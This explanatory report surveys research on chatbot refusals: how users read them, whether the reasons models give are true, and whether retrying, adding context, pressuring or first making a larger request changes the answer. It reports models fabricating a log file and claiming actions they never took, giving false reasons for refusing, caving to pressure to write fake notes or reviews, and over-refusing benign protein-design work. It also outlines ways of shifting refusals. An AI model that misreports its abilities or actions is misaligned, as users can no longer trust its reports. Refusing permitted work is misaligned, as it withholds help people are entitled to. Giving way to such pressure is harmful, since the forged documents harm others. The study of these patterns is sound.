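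Many refusals ended by recommending professional help. The man who had mentioned alcohol found it patronising to be told to see a doctor. The woman who preferred hard refusals was wary of the 988 crisis line because it has access to callers' locations and a call could lead to a police visit. The professionals mostly supported such referrals because they thought a chatbot was too unpredictable to handle a crisis, but one said that giving only a phone number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". Another warned that someone who already felt hopeless might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. That person would be attributing the refusal to something about themselves that won't change, and would have no reason to try again anywhere. Some users did go elsewhere, including one who took the same problem to Google's Gemini.

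The woman who disliked camouflage did like one soft wording, in which the companion app Replika told her, in effect, that it was still learning to talk about the topic. This attributes the refusal to the system rather than the user. It also suggests that the cause may change, so a user might reasonably come back in a month. If the company has no plan to lift the limit, the kinder wording gives the user a less accurate idea of what will happen than a blunter refusal would.

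In the survey, participants rated example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint, and opinions within each group varied widely. Both groups expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones. The examples came from news stories and Reddit, where complaints are more common than praise, and the participants chose to take part. The interviews are good evidence that people read refusals in these ways, but six users are too few to show how common each reading is.

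The preference for hard refusals has a parallel in research on rejection between people. *Softening the Blow of Social Exclusion* (Freedman, Williams and Beer) distinguishes explicit rejection from ignoring someone and from being unclear, and proposes that a clear verbal "no" is better for both sides. The theory is about people, who usually know whether they mean the "no" they give, and this is harder to assume of a chatbot.

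### When the stated reason is wrong

To check whether a stated reason for a refusal is true, researchers need to know what the system could do. They rarely know this, but O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) did in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*. They studied logs from a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. Its configuration was public, so they knew it could not browse the web, run code, open files, produce images or remember earlier conversations.

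O'Brien and colleagues screened 11,429 conversations about the programming language Python and found 450 in which a user seemed to assume an ability that the chatbot lacked. In 30.7% of these, a search for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I don't have access" found an explicit refusal. The rate was 62.9% when users wanted an image or other non-text output, and 25.3% when they wanted the chatbot to use the internet. The researchers suggest that the rates differ because a chatbot can invent a summary of a web page more easily than it can fake a picture in a text window.

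When a user wanted to extract data from a website, a chatbot refused, saying that doing so "is unethical and against the policies of OpenAI". The researchers treat this justification as incorrect because the chatbot had no internet access. Training may also have made the model reluctant to help with such tasks, which can't be ruled out from a log. Either way, the reply would have misled the user about what to try next. Someone who believed it might have explained that the website's owner had given permission, but the chatbot still could not have accessed the site.

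Other users kept asking after the chatbot correctly told them it couldn't do something. One repeatedly asked it to show the contents of a log file. The chatbot first said that it had no access to the file and that the file path was only a placeholder from its own example, but after more requests it made up the contents. Another user wanted the answer to a probability problem, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't run the code and that the calculation was too complex to do by hand. When the user asked for an approximation, it calculated an answer of about 1.62%. To both users, the chatbot seemed to have dropped its refusal, but in the first case it still had no access to the log file.

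The chatbot also claimed abilities it didn't have. It told one user that it had set a reminder for a phone call, and others that it had visited a link or run some code. These false successes may make it harder for users to learn the chatbot's limits. Using IP addresses as a rough stand-in for individual people, O'Brien and colleagues found that 18% of those who assumed the chatbot could use the internet did so in more than one conversation. Nobody repeated the equivalent assumption about images, where refusals were most common. Perhaps users learn something from a clear failure that they don't learn from an invented success. The researchers note that people who got a refusal may instead have stopped using the chatbot, which would also explain why they don't reappear in the logs.

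The models in those logs are now old, and the researchers inferred users' beliefs from their requests. The study also concerns missing abilities, where there is a true answer about what the chatbot can do. A chatbot's claim that it can't do something is harder to check when the task needs no special tool.

Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes a possible example of a false "can't". In one 86-turn conversation, an unnamed commercial model readily analysed the prospects of a startup in the Korean recruitment market. When Lee asked for critical judgements about the model's own provider, it replied that it lacked access to internal documents, though it had none for the other companies either. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", meaning that training has led a model to withhold an analysis it could produce.

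Lee's case is weak evidence about how often such claims are false. Lee was the user, the coder and the translator, and hasn't released the full transcript. The tasks weren't closely matched, since judging whether a company has broken the law is different from assessing a market. Lee also kept pointing out contradictions until the model agreed that its behaviour was "an obvious inconsistency". A model that invents a log file when a user insists may also accept a user's theory about its behaviour under the same pressure. Lee makes no claim about the cause of the pattern or about other models. The case does show that a user can sometimes test a claimed inability by comparing it with what the same model has just done.

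Dai and colleagues treated the reasons models give for refusing as language they have learned to use in refusals. On that view, "this is unethical" may be good evidence that a request resembles those that drew ethical refusals in training, but little help in predicting what would change the answer.

### Can models predict their own refusals?

A user could also ask the model directly whether it would ever help with a certain request. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models' answers to this kind of question. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a request and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It then received the same request in a new conversation that did not include its prediction. The study used 300 requests, from harmless to clearly harmful, each worded in three ways.

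Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its own behaviour correctly 95.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 93.0%, GPT-5.2 88.9% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. To separate real self-knowledge from a habit of predicting refusal, Gondil used a measure called sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of refused requests that the model had predicted it would refuse, and F is the share of answered requests that it had wrongly predicted it would refuse. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so d′ is zero for a model whose predictions carry no information and rises as they improve. Llama and Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same score (3.29 and 3.25), but Llama was less accurate because it predicted far too many refusals.

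The models' predictions were much less accurate for requests that a model refused in some wordings and answered in others. There were 75 of these requests for GPT-5.2, between 32 and 38 for each Claude model, and 18 for Llama. Accuracy on them ranged from 56% to 79%. Each request had three wordings, which normally split two to one, so always guessing the more common outcome would be right about 67% of the time. The models did little better than that, and sometimes worse. When GPT-5.2 was wrong, it still gave its highest confidence rating 80% of the time.

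Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate near 50%, and concludes that models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. This is much weaker evidence than it appears, because each request was tried in only three wordings, so its refusal rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%. The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. When Gondil counted partial refusals as answers, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 56.8%.

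When Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted whether it would refuse, it nearly always predicted a refusal and then answered (60 cases, compared with 3 of the reverse). A user who asked that model about its limits would have heard that they were stricter than they were in practice. GPT-5.2 erred about equally in both directions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanation of one decision helps others predict its next one. But about 7% of explanations from leading models, and about 15% from two very small ones, misled every predictor. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and causing four women to die by acting. It did nothing, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it acted. The study tested decisions in general rather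 than refusals, but a user who relies on the principle stated in a refusal to plan a second try runs the same risk of being misled.

### True reasons that still mislead

Even an accurate reason may not reveal what would change the answer. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, shows this with rule systems whose decisions a computer can check exactly, including US rules for public housing. In one case, a family has assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies it. A model given the rules and the application explained that the family's assets were too high. That is true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

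Arunkumar V calls the missing quality recourse validity. An explanation has recourse validity if changing the facts it cites, without changing the request, could reverse the decision. When several reasons independently block a request, the explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from each. The housing explanation cited the assets but not the property, so it failed.

The study covered 20 models and seven rule systems. When a refusal had several reasons, 37% of the explanations that gave one complete and correct reason would still have left the person with a refusal. Leading models gave workable explanations in 92 to 99% of such cases, much more often than small models. Asking a model to list every rule behind the decision helped the weaker models. Checking only whether the stated reason was correct identified the explanations that would fail no better than chance.

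Chatbot refusals can have several independent causes too. In the shop's chat, for example, the model may refuse the firework question because the information could be dangerous. Explaining about Saturday's display might resolve that concern, but the shop's rule about discussing only orders would still apply. The models in Arunkumar V's main test could read every rule that applied, whereas a chatbot that knows the shop's instructions often can't see the filter that checks its replies. It may therefore leave out a reason even when the user asks for all of them.

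## Does trying again or arguing change the answer?

A user who can't rely on the stated reason can still test a refusal by sending another message. After "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the firework user might repeat the question, add that Saturday's display has a permit, plead that the whole village is counting on it, or come back next month. Repeating the question changes only the random draw. The permit is new context, a fact that could affect whether the developer's rules allow an answer. The plea is just pressure, because the village's disappointment doesn't make the information safer to give. By next month, the company may have changed the model.

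### Sending the same request again

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) measured how often repetition alone changes the answer. Jordan gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 7,664 prompts from public tests. When a model refused a prompt outside the plainly harmful group, Jordan sent that prompt four more times, each in a new conversation. The share of prompts that drew both refusals and answers was 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 9% and 11% for the other four models. Jordan concludes that a first refusal is usually stable.

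These percentages are rough. Two other AI models judged each reply, and Jordan counted only the replies they agreed on, but they disagreed most about the borderline replies that matter here. Under the most lenient way of counting, every model's share rose to between 22% and 35%. The count also leaves out any prompt that a model refused at first and then answered all four times. A user who tries again after a refusal would therefore see the answer change somewhat more often than the main figures suggest.

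Part of the variation comes from the reasoning that many newer models write before they reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compared up to 25 replies to each prompt, some of which shared the same written reasoning. In all four models tested, the decision whether to refuse was much more consistent among replies that shared the same reasoning than among replies that shared only the prompt. Trying again can produce different reasoning, which can lead to a different decision.

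Smaller models seem to change their answers more often. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each. The attempts used four temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks words. An AI judge labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. Most of these had only a few exceptions, and fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label on 7% to 12% of all prompts. Some prompts changed label even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely word. Larsen attributes this to tiny differences in computation and to inconsistency in the judge.

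Stability varied widely with the subject of the request. By Larsen's 16-out-of-20 standard, 89% of requests for copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that models' answers vary when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

Some large models refused clearly harmful requests every time. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 biology prompts that any well-designed model should refuse and sent each one five times to 19 models. Seven models, including GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and four versions of Claude, refused all 75 times. This doesn't prove they would always refuse, since a model that answers one such request in 25 would still have about a 5% chance of refusing 75 in a row. Three other models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, each refused only once in 75 attempts, so a user would hardly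 ever have needed to persist.

A single reply can also hide how much a model's answers vary. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia pages, and reran some of these requests 100 times each. GPT-4.1 refused the page "History of abortion" every time and never refused the unrelated page "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in any of the regular checks. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times, and the other 12 times it didn't say it was refusing but still failed to repeat the text, so retrying never produced the page.

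### Adding a relevant fact

Developers intend legitimate context to change some refusals, but researchers have tested this less directly than they have tested repetition. The main test by Weidener and colleagues comes fairly close to a direct test, because it shows whether models respond to the facts in a request. They wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, changing only whether the protein came from a human, a dangerous germ, or the group of organisms and toxins under the strictest controls.

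Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the requests about human proteins, 54% of those about dangerous germs and 82% of those in the strictest group. Its answer depended heavily on which protein was involved, so a researcher who had left that out would have had good reason to add it. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 92%, 97% and 95% of requests in the same three groups. A researcher working on an ordinary human protein had already given Kimi the most reassuring fact available, and it usually refused anyway. The nurse who asked about painkillers was in a similar position.

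A good cause may not count as relevant context. Jordan changed only whether a request would benefit other people or the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 74.8% of the requests that would benefit other people and 76.5% of those that would benefit the user, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result comes from one model, and the change didn't address why the model had refused. For example, dangerous instructions are still dangerous when a charity asks for them.

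Context can't help if the refusal comes from a filter that ignores it. Jordan found that a filter accounted for half of Claude Opus 5's refusals across the 7,664 prompts, and about two-thirds of those blocks were on prompts that the tests' creators had labelled benign. Filters blocked almost nothing for Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini. Jordan thinks only refusals written by the model can change in response to the conversation.

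Neither study measured how often a model answers a request it had refused once the user adds a true fact that addresses its concern. Matched pairs of refused and answered requests in real logs come closer, but the users also changed other things between attempts. The case for mentioning the firework permit therefore rests more on what OpenAI says it wants its models to do than on a measured success rate.

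### Pressure without new information

People also argue by insisting, flattering or describing how much is at stake for them. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models from 13 companies in nine such scenes. In each scene, a user sends four messages, becoming more insistent. Every model received the same messages in the same order, whatever it replied, and went through each scene twice.

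In four of the scenes, the user wants a document that the model shouldn't write:

- a doctor's note for a sick day they didn't take
- a reference letter signed with a former manager's name
- five fake customer reviews
- a thesis paragraph that leaves out the study sites that don't support the argument

In two others, the user insists on something false, such as 5 × 9 = 54. In the remaining three, the user wants the model to endorse a risky plan, such as quitting work to day-trade.

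Before running any models, Parikh wrote down the position that a model should keep in each scene. Six AI coders then labelled each conversation as "held" or "folded". A conversation counted as folded if the model abandoned the position in a single reply, even if it recovered later, or if it took back a warning. Parikh separately labelled 198 of the conversations by hand. The coders' agreement with those labels was between 0.84 and 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

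Models gave way in 22% of conversations in the three scenes Parikh wrote first and 34% in the six added later. Parikh kept a later scene only if some of the 11 models in a trial group gave way and others didn't, since a scene in which every model holds firm can't reveal a difference between them. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often models give way in ordinary use.

Newer and more capable models gave in less often. The correlation between how often a model gave in and its score on a public index of AI capability was −0.64 in the first set of scenes and −0.69 in the second, where −1 would mean that every more capable model gave in less. The pattern also appeared among models from the same company. Capability and release date rise together so closely that Parikh couldn't tell which one matters. Someone who learned in 2024 that a chatbot gives in when pushed may now have outdated expectations.

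In the later scenes, Anthropic's models folded in 7% of conversations, OpenAI's in 38%, Google's in 44% and Meta's in 58%. Much of the difference between companies comes from one scene, in which a student is leaving nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop. OpenAI's recent models typically warned the student twice, then apologised for the warnings when the student asked them to "just be happy for me". Parikh counts this as folding but accepts that many readers would find it reasonable. The scene also doesn't show a model reversing a refusal, because the student only wanted a kinder response.

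Most models that wrote the doctor's note or the fake reviews had not refused first. In the doctor's note scene, 94% of the folds came in the model's first reply, before the user mentioned that their job was at risk. In the fake reviews scene, 79% did. In the scenes about risky plans, by contrast, most folds came in the third or fourth reply. Pressure seems to have been better at getting models to withdraw advice than at getting them to write something they had already refused to write.

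Parikh didn't test repeating the request four times without pleading. Some of the late compliance might have happened anyway, since each reply is another random draw. Some messages also did more than apply pressure. In the reviews scene, the user eventually asks for the reviews "just as examples", which changes the stated purpose as well as the tone.

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated test of six older models. In that test, 6.6% of conversations that began with a refusal ended in compliance, compared with 54.7% of all conversations. The requests the models refused at the start may simply have been the harder ones.

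### Asking for less

A user can also respond to a refusal by asking for something smaller. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique when the person makes the large request expecting a refusal. In the original 1975 field experiment, the technique raised agreement with the smaller request from 16.7% to 50%. Jordan tested whether it also works on nine AI models.

The test used 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. Each question also had a larger version. For the agency question, this asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool. Jordan asked the smaller question in four conditions: on its own, after a harmless question about the same subject, after the larger version of the same question, and after a large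 request about something unrelated. He asked each model every question ten times in each condition. The table shows how often each model gave the opinion.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After an unrelated large request | After the larger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 44.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 16.3% | 32.3% |
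| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 13.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 2.0% | 12.0% |

The figures for the unrelated request come from a separate round. In that round, the direct and larger-version results were within about two percentage points of those shown.

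Asking for the larger version first made four Claude models, including Opus 5, more likely to answer, and made Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro less likely to. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were small enough to be due to chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed in opposite directions even though they answered the direct question about equally often. A user who learned from Opus 5 that scaling back a request helps would be wrong to expect the same from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

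Opus 5 refused the larger request outright in 57.5% of conversations, and its partial answers in others sometimes already contained much of the ranking. When Jordan counted only the outright refusals, the gain was still 27 or 34 percentage points, depending on how the conversations were weighted.

Every model answered the smaller question more often after its own larger version than after an unrelated large request, although for two models the difference could be chance. Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with the refusal they have just given. In nearly all of the direct refusals Jordan examined, the model objected that it would only be guessing. Asking for one opinion, rather than an objectively correct answer, largely avoids that objection. This explains why scaling down the request helps, but not why the models react so differently to having refused something.

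For ordinary refusals, asking for a larger version first produced no clear gain on any of the six models tested. The requests came from public tests, and the models had sometimes refused them and sometimes answered them. Most were for something the user could use, such as instructions, code or a message to send. A smaller set of instructions can still be used, so the original objection still applies.

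Jordan had 265 of these requests reworded to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the new versions every time, compared with about 29 expected if the rewording had made no difference. Users would have received an explanation instead of the instructions or code, so this result doesn't mean that the models reversed 263 refusals. An explanation would satisfy someone who wanted to understand the topic, but not someone who needed the instructions or code.

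### The same request weeks later

Dai and colleagues tentatively linked two shifts in refusal rates to the news of 2025. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, with no such rise in GPT-5 or in OpenAI's separate filter. GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from 0% to 20%, a change of only two pages. Each topic had only about ten pages, and the regular checks sent each page once, so a few chance refusals could look like a change of policy. Dai and colleagues used the 100-fold reruns to check for this and concluded that abortion refusals probably had increased.

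Over the monitoring period, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 5.6% of the 3,121 pages on some attempts but repeated them on others. GPT-5 did the same with 2.0% of the pages. These figures include both random variation and real updates. For DeepSeek, the share was 0.2% in English and 0.1% in Chinese. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on subjects politically sensitive in China. Since its answers almost never changed, a user would have gained little by trying again a few weeks later.

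A new version of a model can be stricter or more lenient than the last. GPT-5 refused less than a third as many of the Wikipedia requests as GPT-4.1, so a user who waited for that update had a better chance of an answer. Claude became stricter for researchers who used it for protein design. Weidener and colleagues compared 703 matched attempts on Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the two versions differed on only six. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, 112 attempts changed from an answer to a refusal and one changed the other way. Opus 4.7 refused 77% of the requests about ordinary human proteins, up from 33%. It was no better at catching the most dangerous requests, because the earlier versions already refused all of those.

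### When is it worth persisting?

Sending a request again is reasonable when the request is harmless and the rule against it seems unclear, as with quoting a text or giving an opinion. It takes a few seconds, and some of these requests get different answers on different attempts. But most refusals in Jordan's repeated trials didn't change, so a user who has had the same refusal several times will probably get it again.

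The firework user would do best to mention the permit first, because OpenAI wants its models to take apparent intent into account. If a general explanation would be enough, asking for one is even more likely to work, since the models in Jordan's test nearly always gave it. Pleading that the village will be disappointed shouldn't change the answer, and the evidence from the doctor's note suggests that it seldom does.

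Persistence is unlikely to work when a model consistently refuses clearly harmful requests, or when the refusal comes from a filter. Waiting for an update makes sense only for someone who can accept a worse result, like the researchers who moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. All of these studies used programming interfaces, so the odds may differ in a consumer app, which has its own instructions and filters.

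## What can a user conclude from a second attempt?

If the firework user asks again and is refused again, the limit is only slightly more likely to be fixed than it seemed after the first refusal. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much a user can learn from each try.

### Learning from refusals

Suppose there are only two kinds of limit, and the user initially thinks they are equally likely. If the limit is fixed, the chatbot never answers. If it is variable, the chatbot answers 20% of the time. The result of one try has no effect on the next.

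Imagine 1,000 users in this position, half of them facing a fixed limit. On the first try, all 500 of those users get a refusal, and so do 400 of the 500 who face a variable limit. So 500 of the 900 refused users, or 56%, face a fixed limit. If everyone without an answer keeps trying, 256 of the users with a variable limit will still be waiting after the third try. By then, 500 of the remaining 756 users, or 66%, face a fixed limit. After n refusals, the general formula is:

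P(fixed) = 1 / (1 + 0.8ⁿ)

The chance that the next try works is 20% of the probability that the limit is variable.

| Refusals so far | Probability that the limit is fixed | Chance that the next try works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 66% | 6.8% |
| 5 | 75% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.9% |

Even after ten refusals, about one user in ten is facing a variable limit and has been unlucky. "Fixed" here means only that the limit holds in practice, so the nurse who asked about painkillers could not learn what the developer intended by counting refusals.

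The results depend heavily on the invented numbers. If the chatbot answered requests under a variable limit half the time, three refusals would make a fixed limit 89% likely. If it answered them only 5% of the time, ten refusals would make a fixed limit just 63% likely. Starting with a 50% chance that the limit is variable is also optimistic for the user. For most of the models in Jordan's repeated trials, only about one refused request in ten got mixed results. If one refused request in ten were under a variable limit, and the chatbot answered those 20% of the time, the next try would have a 2% chance of working instead of 8.9%.

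### When to stop

Another try is worth making as long as its chance of working, multiplied by the value of an answer, exceeds the cost of the try:

p × V > c

The user only has to consider the next try. Each refusal lowers p, so a try that isn't worth making now won't be worth making after another refusal.

Suppose an answer would save the user ten minutes of searching, and a retry takes five seconds. Ten minutes is 120 times as long as five seconds, so the user should keep trying until the chance of success falls below 1 in 120. In the original model, this happens after 15 refusals. Before the 15th try, the user would be 96% sure that the limit was fixed but should still retry. Someone who follows this rule after a first refusal has about a 42% chance of getting an answer before giving up.

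If each try took a minute, perhaps because the model reasons at length before replying, the user should stop after one refusal. An 8.9% chance of saving ten minutes saves only 53 seconds on average, which is less than the try itself would take. If each try took five seconds but only one in ten refused requests were variable, the user should make five more tries after the first refusal instead of 14.

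People who think a limit is probably fixed may still keep retrying because checking takes almost no effort. Retrying therefore doesn't necessarily mean they believe they can persuade the chatbot. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations that Kireyev (2026) analysed in *RAW*, 41% of the messages users sent right after a refusal were empty and only prompted a new reply.

Repeated requests take time, and a company may treat them as a jailbreak attempt. The rule also leaves out harm to other people, so under it the man who wanted a woman's home address might have good reason to keep asking.

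### Learning from an answer

A user learns much more from one answer than from one refusal. If fixed limits always hold, a single answer proves that the limit wasn't fixed, but even many refusals can't prove that it was.

Real safeguards sometimes fail, so suppose that a limit the developer meant to be fixed gives way 1% of the time. The user gets one refusal and then one answer. The probability that the developer meant the limit to be fixed is now:

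(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.20) ≈ 6%

It was 55% after the refusal. It would take about 14 more refusals in a row to bring it back to that level.

This calculation still assumes the user began with no idea which kind of limit was more likely. The man who asked for the home address saw the same sequence of results, but he could have known from common sense or the developer's published rules that the limit was almost certainly meant to be fixed. If he had started 99% sure of that, he should still be 86% sure after getting the address.

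### Crediting the wording

Many people change their wording when they try again, which makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose 1,000 users each run into a variable limit and rephrase once, and the wording makes no difference. The chatbot will still answer about 200 of them, who may credit the new wording. If those 200 reuse their new wording against another variable limit, it will seem to work again for about 40 of them, and a third time for about eight. Those eight have seen their wording succeed every time, so they may well recommend it to others even though it has no effect.

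What they lack is a comparison. Matute, Blanco and colleagues (2015), in *Illusions of causality*, review twenty years of their own experiments on how people come to see a cause where there is only coincidence. They use a measure called Δp, which is the probability of an outcome when someone takes an action minus its probability when they don't:

Δp = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Of the 1,000 users who rephrased, 200 got an answer (a) and 800 didn't (b). The same counts for users who sent the same words again would be c and d, but in this example nobody did that. If another 1,000 users had, about 200 would also have got an answer, and Δp would be zero.

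People often see an effect even when they have all four numbers. In a typical experiment, participants imagine that they are doctors and read the records of 40 or 50 invented patients, some of whom took a drug. The patients recover equally often with and without it, but participants often judge that the drug works. When the supposed cause is the person's own action, psychologists call the mistake an illusion of control. In a classic experiment described in *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory*, Alloy and Abramson asked people how much control a button gave them over a green light. In some conditions the button did nothing, and people were more likely to overestimate their control when the light came on often.

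Users should therefore be most easily misled when a chatbot usually answers a request. In the earlier example, the firework question got an answer 70% of the time. A user who added "please" after a refusal would have a 70% chance of getting an answer even if the word had no effect.

Matute and colleagues also report that the illusion is stronger when the supposed cause is present on most occasions. This applies to a user who rephrases after every refusal, because they have many chances to see new wording followed by an answer and few to see what would have happened if they had repeated the old wording.

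Resending the request a few times before changing it might help. In an experiment reported in *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, some participants first went through a series of trials in which the outcome was common even without the supposed cause. They later formed a weaker causal illusion than participants who had not, or none at all.

But a fair comparison takes more tries than most people would make. Suppose a user tries the old and new wording five times each. If both have a 20% chance of getting an answer on each try, the new wording will get more answers than the old 34% of the time. If the new wording doubles the chance to 40%, it will get more answers 64% of the time. So even after ten tries, getting more answers with the new wording is only modest evidence that it helped.

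New wording sometimes helps, but a single success is weak evidence that it did. If a user initially thinks the new wording is equally likely to have no effect or to raise the chance of compliance from 20% to 40%, one success should raise their confidence that it helped from 50% to only 67%.

An illusion of control can also make people keep trying. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020) asked 70 adults to light a bulb on a screen by choosing between two buttons, though their choice had no effect. The bulb lit up on 70% of tries for one group, 50% for another and 30% for a third, and people who saw it light more often felt more in control.

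Everyone then played for money. The bulb lit half the time, and the payment for each success shrank from ten cents to one. Participants could stop whenever they liked. The groups continued for an average of 169, 159 and 148 tries respectively, and people who had felt more in control tended to continue longer. The real differences may have been larger, because the game ended after 200 tries and 48 of the 70 participants reached that limit.

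Continuing in that game took time but no money. Studer and colleagues also tested 99 men in a rigged contest that cost two cents a round to enter, against an invented opponent who won more and more often. Men who had earlier seen the bulb light 75% of the time stayed in about 18 rounds longer than those who had seen it light 25% of the time. This time, the men's ratings of their own control didn't explain the difference. The evidence that early success makes people persist is therefore stronger than the evidence that they persist because they feel in control.

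### Persisting after the answers stop

Irregular success can also make people slow to notice that success has become impossible. People and animals rewarded only some of the time tend to keep trying longer after the rewards stop than those rewarded every time. Psychologists have studied this partial reinforcement effect since the 1940s. *Intermittent Reinforcement and the Persistence of Behavior* (Hogarth and Villeval, 2010) quotes a textbook's claim that pigeons trained on an irregular schedule may respond more than 10,000 times after the rewards end.

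Hogarth and Villeval tested the effect on 210 people in Lyon, most of them students. Participants counted letters in meaningless paragraphs in two-minute periods. They had to complete 15 periods, after which they could leave before any new one. They lost one point for each period they started.

One group earned a point for every correct answer in every period. Two other groups earned three points per correct answer, but only in a third of the periods, so all three groups could earn about the same amount. The paid periods came at regular intervals for one of these two groups and at random for the other. After period 20, the payments stopped for everyone without warning.

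Only 29% of the people who had been paid every time were still working after period 25, and 2% stayed until the experiment ended after period 35. Among people with regular gaps between payments, 8% stayed to the end, compared with 20% of those with random gaps. Both groups with gaps differed clearly from the group paid every time, but the difference between regular and random gaps could have been due to chance.

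Unpredictable payment also put some people off. In the random group, 36% left before the payments stopped, compared with 20% of those paid every time. A chatbot that answers erratically might likewise drive some users away early and keep others trying long after they should have stopped.

Staying on could be reasonable, given what the participants knew. Hogarth and Villeval worked out what someone would do if they updated their beliefs after every period, much like the user in the model above. If they considered all the earlier periods, they would stay until the end, because nobody had told them that the payments could stop for good. Someone who considered only the last few periods could reasonably leave sooner.

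*Affective–associative two-process theory* describes one explanation of the effect, which is that it takes more failures to disprove an expectation of occasional success. For example, a chatbot user who is used to getting an answer one time in five will see ten refusals in a row about 11% of the time, even if nothing has changed. A user who is used to getting an answer nine times in ten will see three refusals in a row only 0.1% of the time. If an update makes both limits fixed, the second user can reasonably conclude after three refusals that something has changed, while the first may still be unsure after ten.

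Frequent success made people persist in the light bulb experiment, which seems to conflict with the Lyon result. But the bulb still lit half the time while the researchers measured persistence, whereas the payments in Lyon stopped completely. Early success may make people more willing to continue while an activity still sometimes works, and quicker to notice when it stops working. Neither experiment involved a chatbot, so it is uncertain how strongly either effect applies to retrying a refused request.

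### When earlier tries affect later ones

The statistical model assumes that each try is independent. Regenerating a reply comes close to this, because the AI usually starts from the same conversation each time. If the user instead types a new message below the refusal, the AI reads the refusal along with the new request.

In Jordan's door-in-the-face test, five of the nine models were less likely to answer a question right after refusing an unrelated request, and two were more likely to. The change of subject may have contributed, since Jordan didn't rule this out by testing a harmless question about a different subject.

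A filter can make the result of a second attempt depend much more on the first. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, software that continues a conversation after a filter has blocked a reply will get more refusals unless the developer removes or rephrases the message that triggered the filter, or clears the conversation.

Repeated refusals in the same conversation can therefore be much less informative than they look. In the extreme case, one refusal guarantees that every later try in that conversation will fail. After ten refusals, the probability that the limit is fixed would then still be 56%, not 90%, because the user learned nothing from the last nine. A try in a new conversation would have an 8.9% chance of working.

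A second attempt may go to a different model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that they can usually get an answer to a request blocked by a filter by sending it to another Claude model. Anthropic's app can make this switch automatically, and it displays a notice when it does. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns users that if they switch back, the same safeguards may block the reply again while the original request is still in the conversation. A user who misses the notice might think that Opus 5 had changed its answer, when a different model had answered and the limit on Opus 5 was still in place.

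## What do users do after a refusal?

In chat logs, most users leave the conversation after a refusal. Kireyev analysed about 22,200 conversations in which the chatbot's first reply was a refusal, and in about 86% of them the user sent nothing more. Few people calculate when another try is worth the time, as the firework user could with a stopping rule.

That figure is hard to interpret on its own. Many people also leave after getting an answer, which may be all they wanted. To measure the effect of a refusal, a researcher has to estimate how many of the same users would have stayed if the chatbot had answered.

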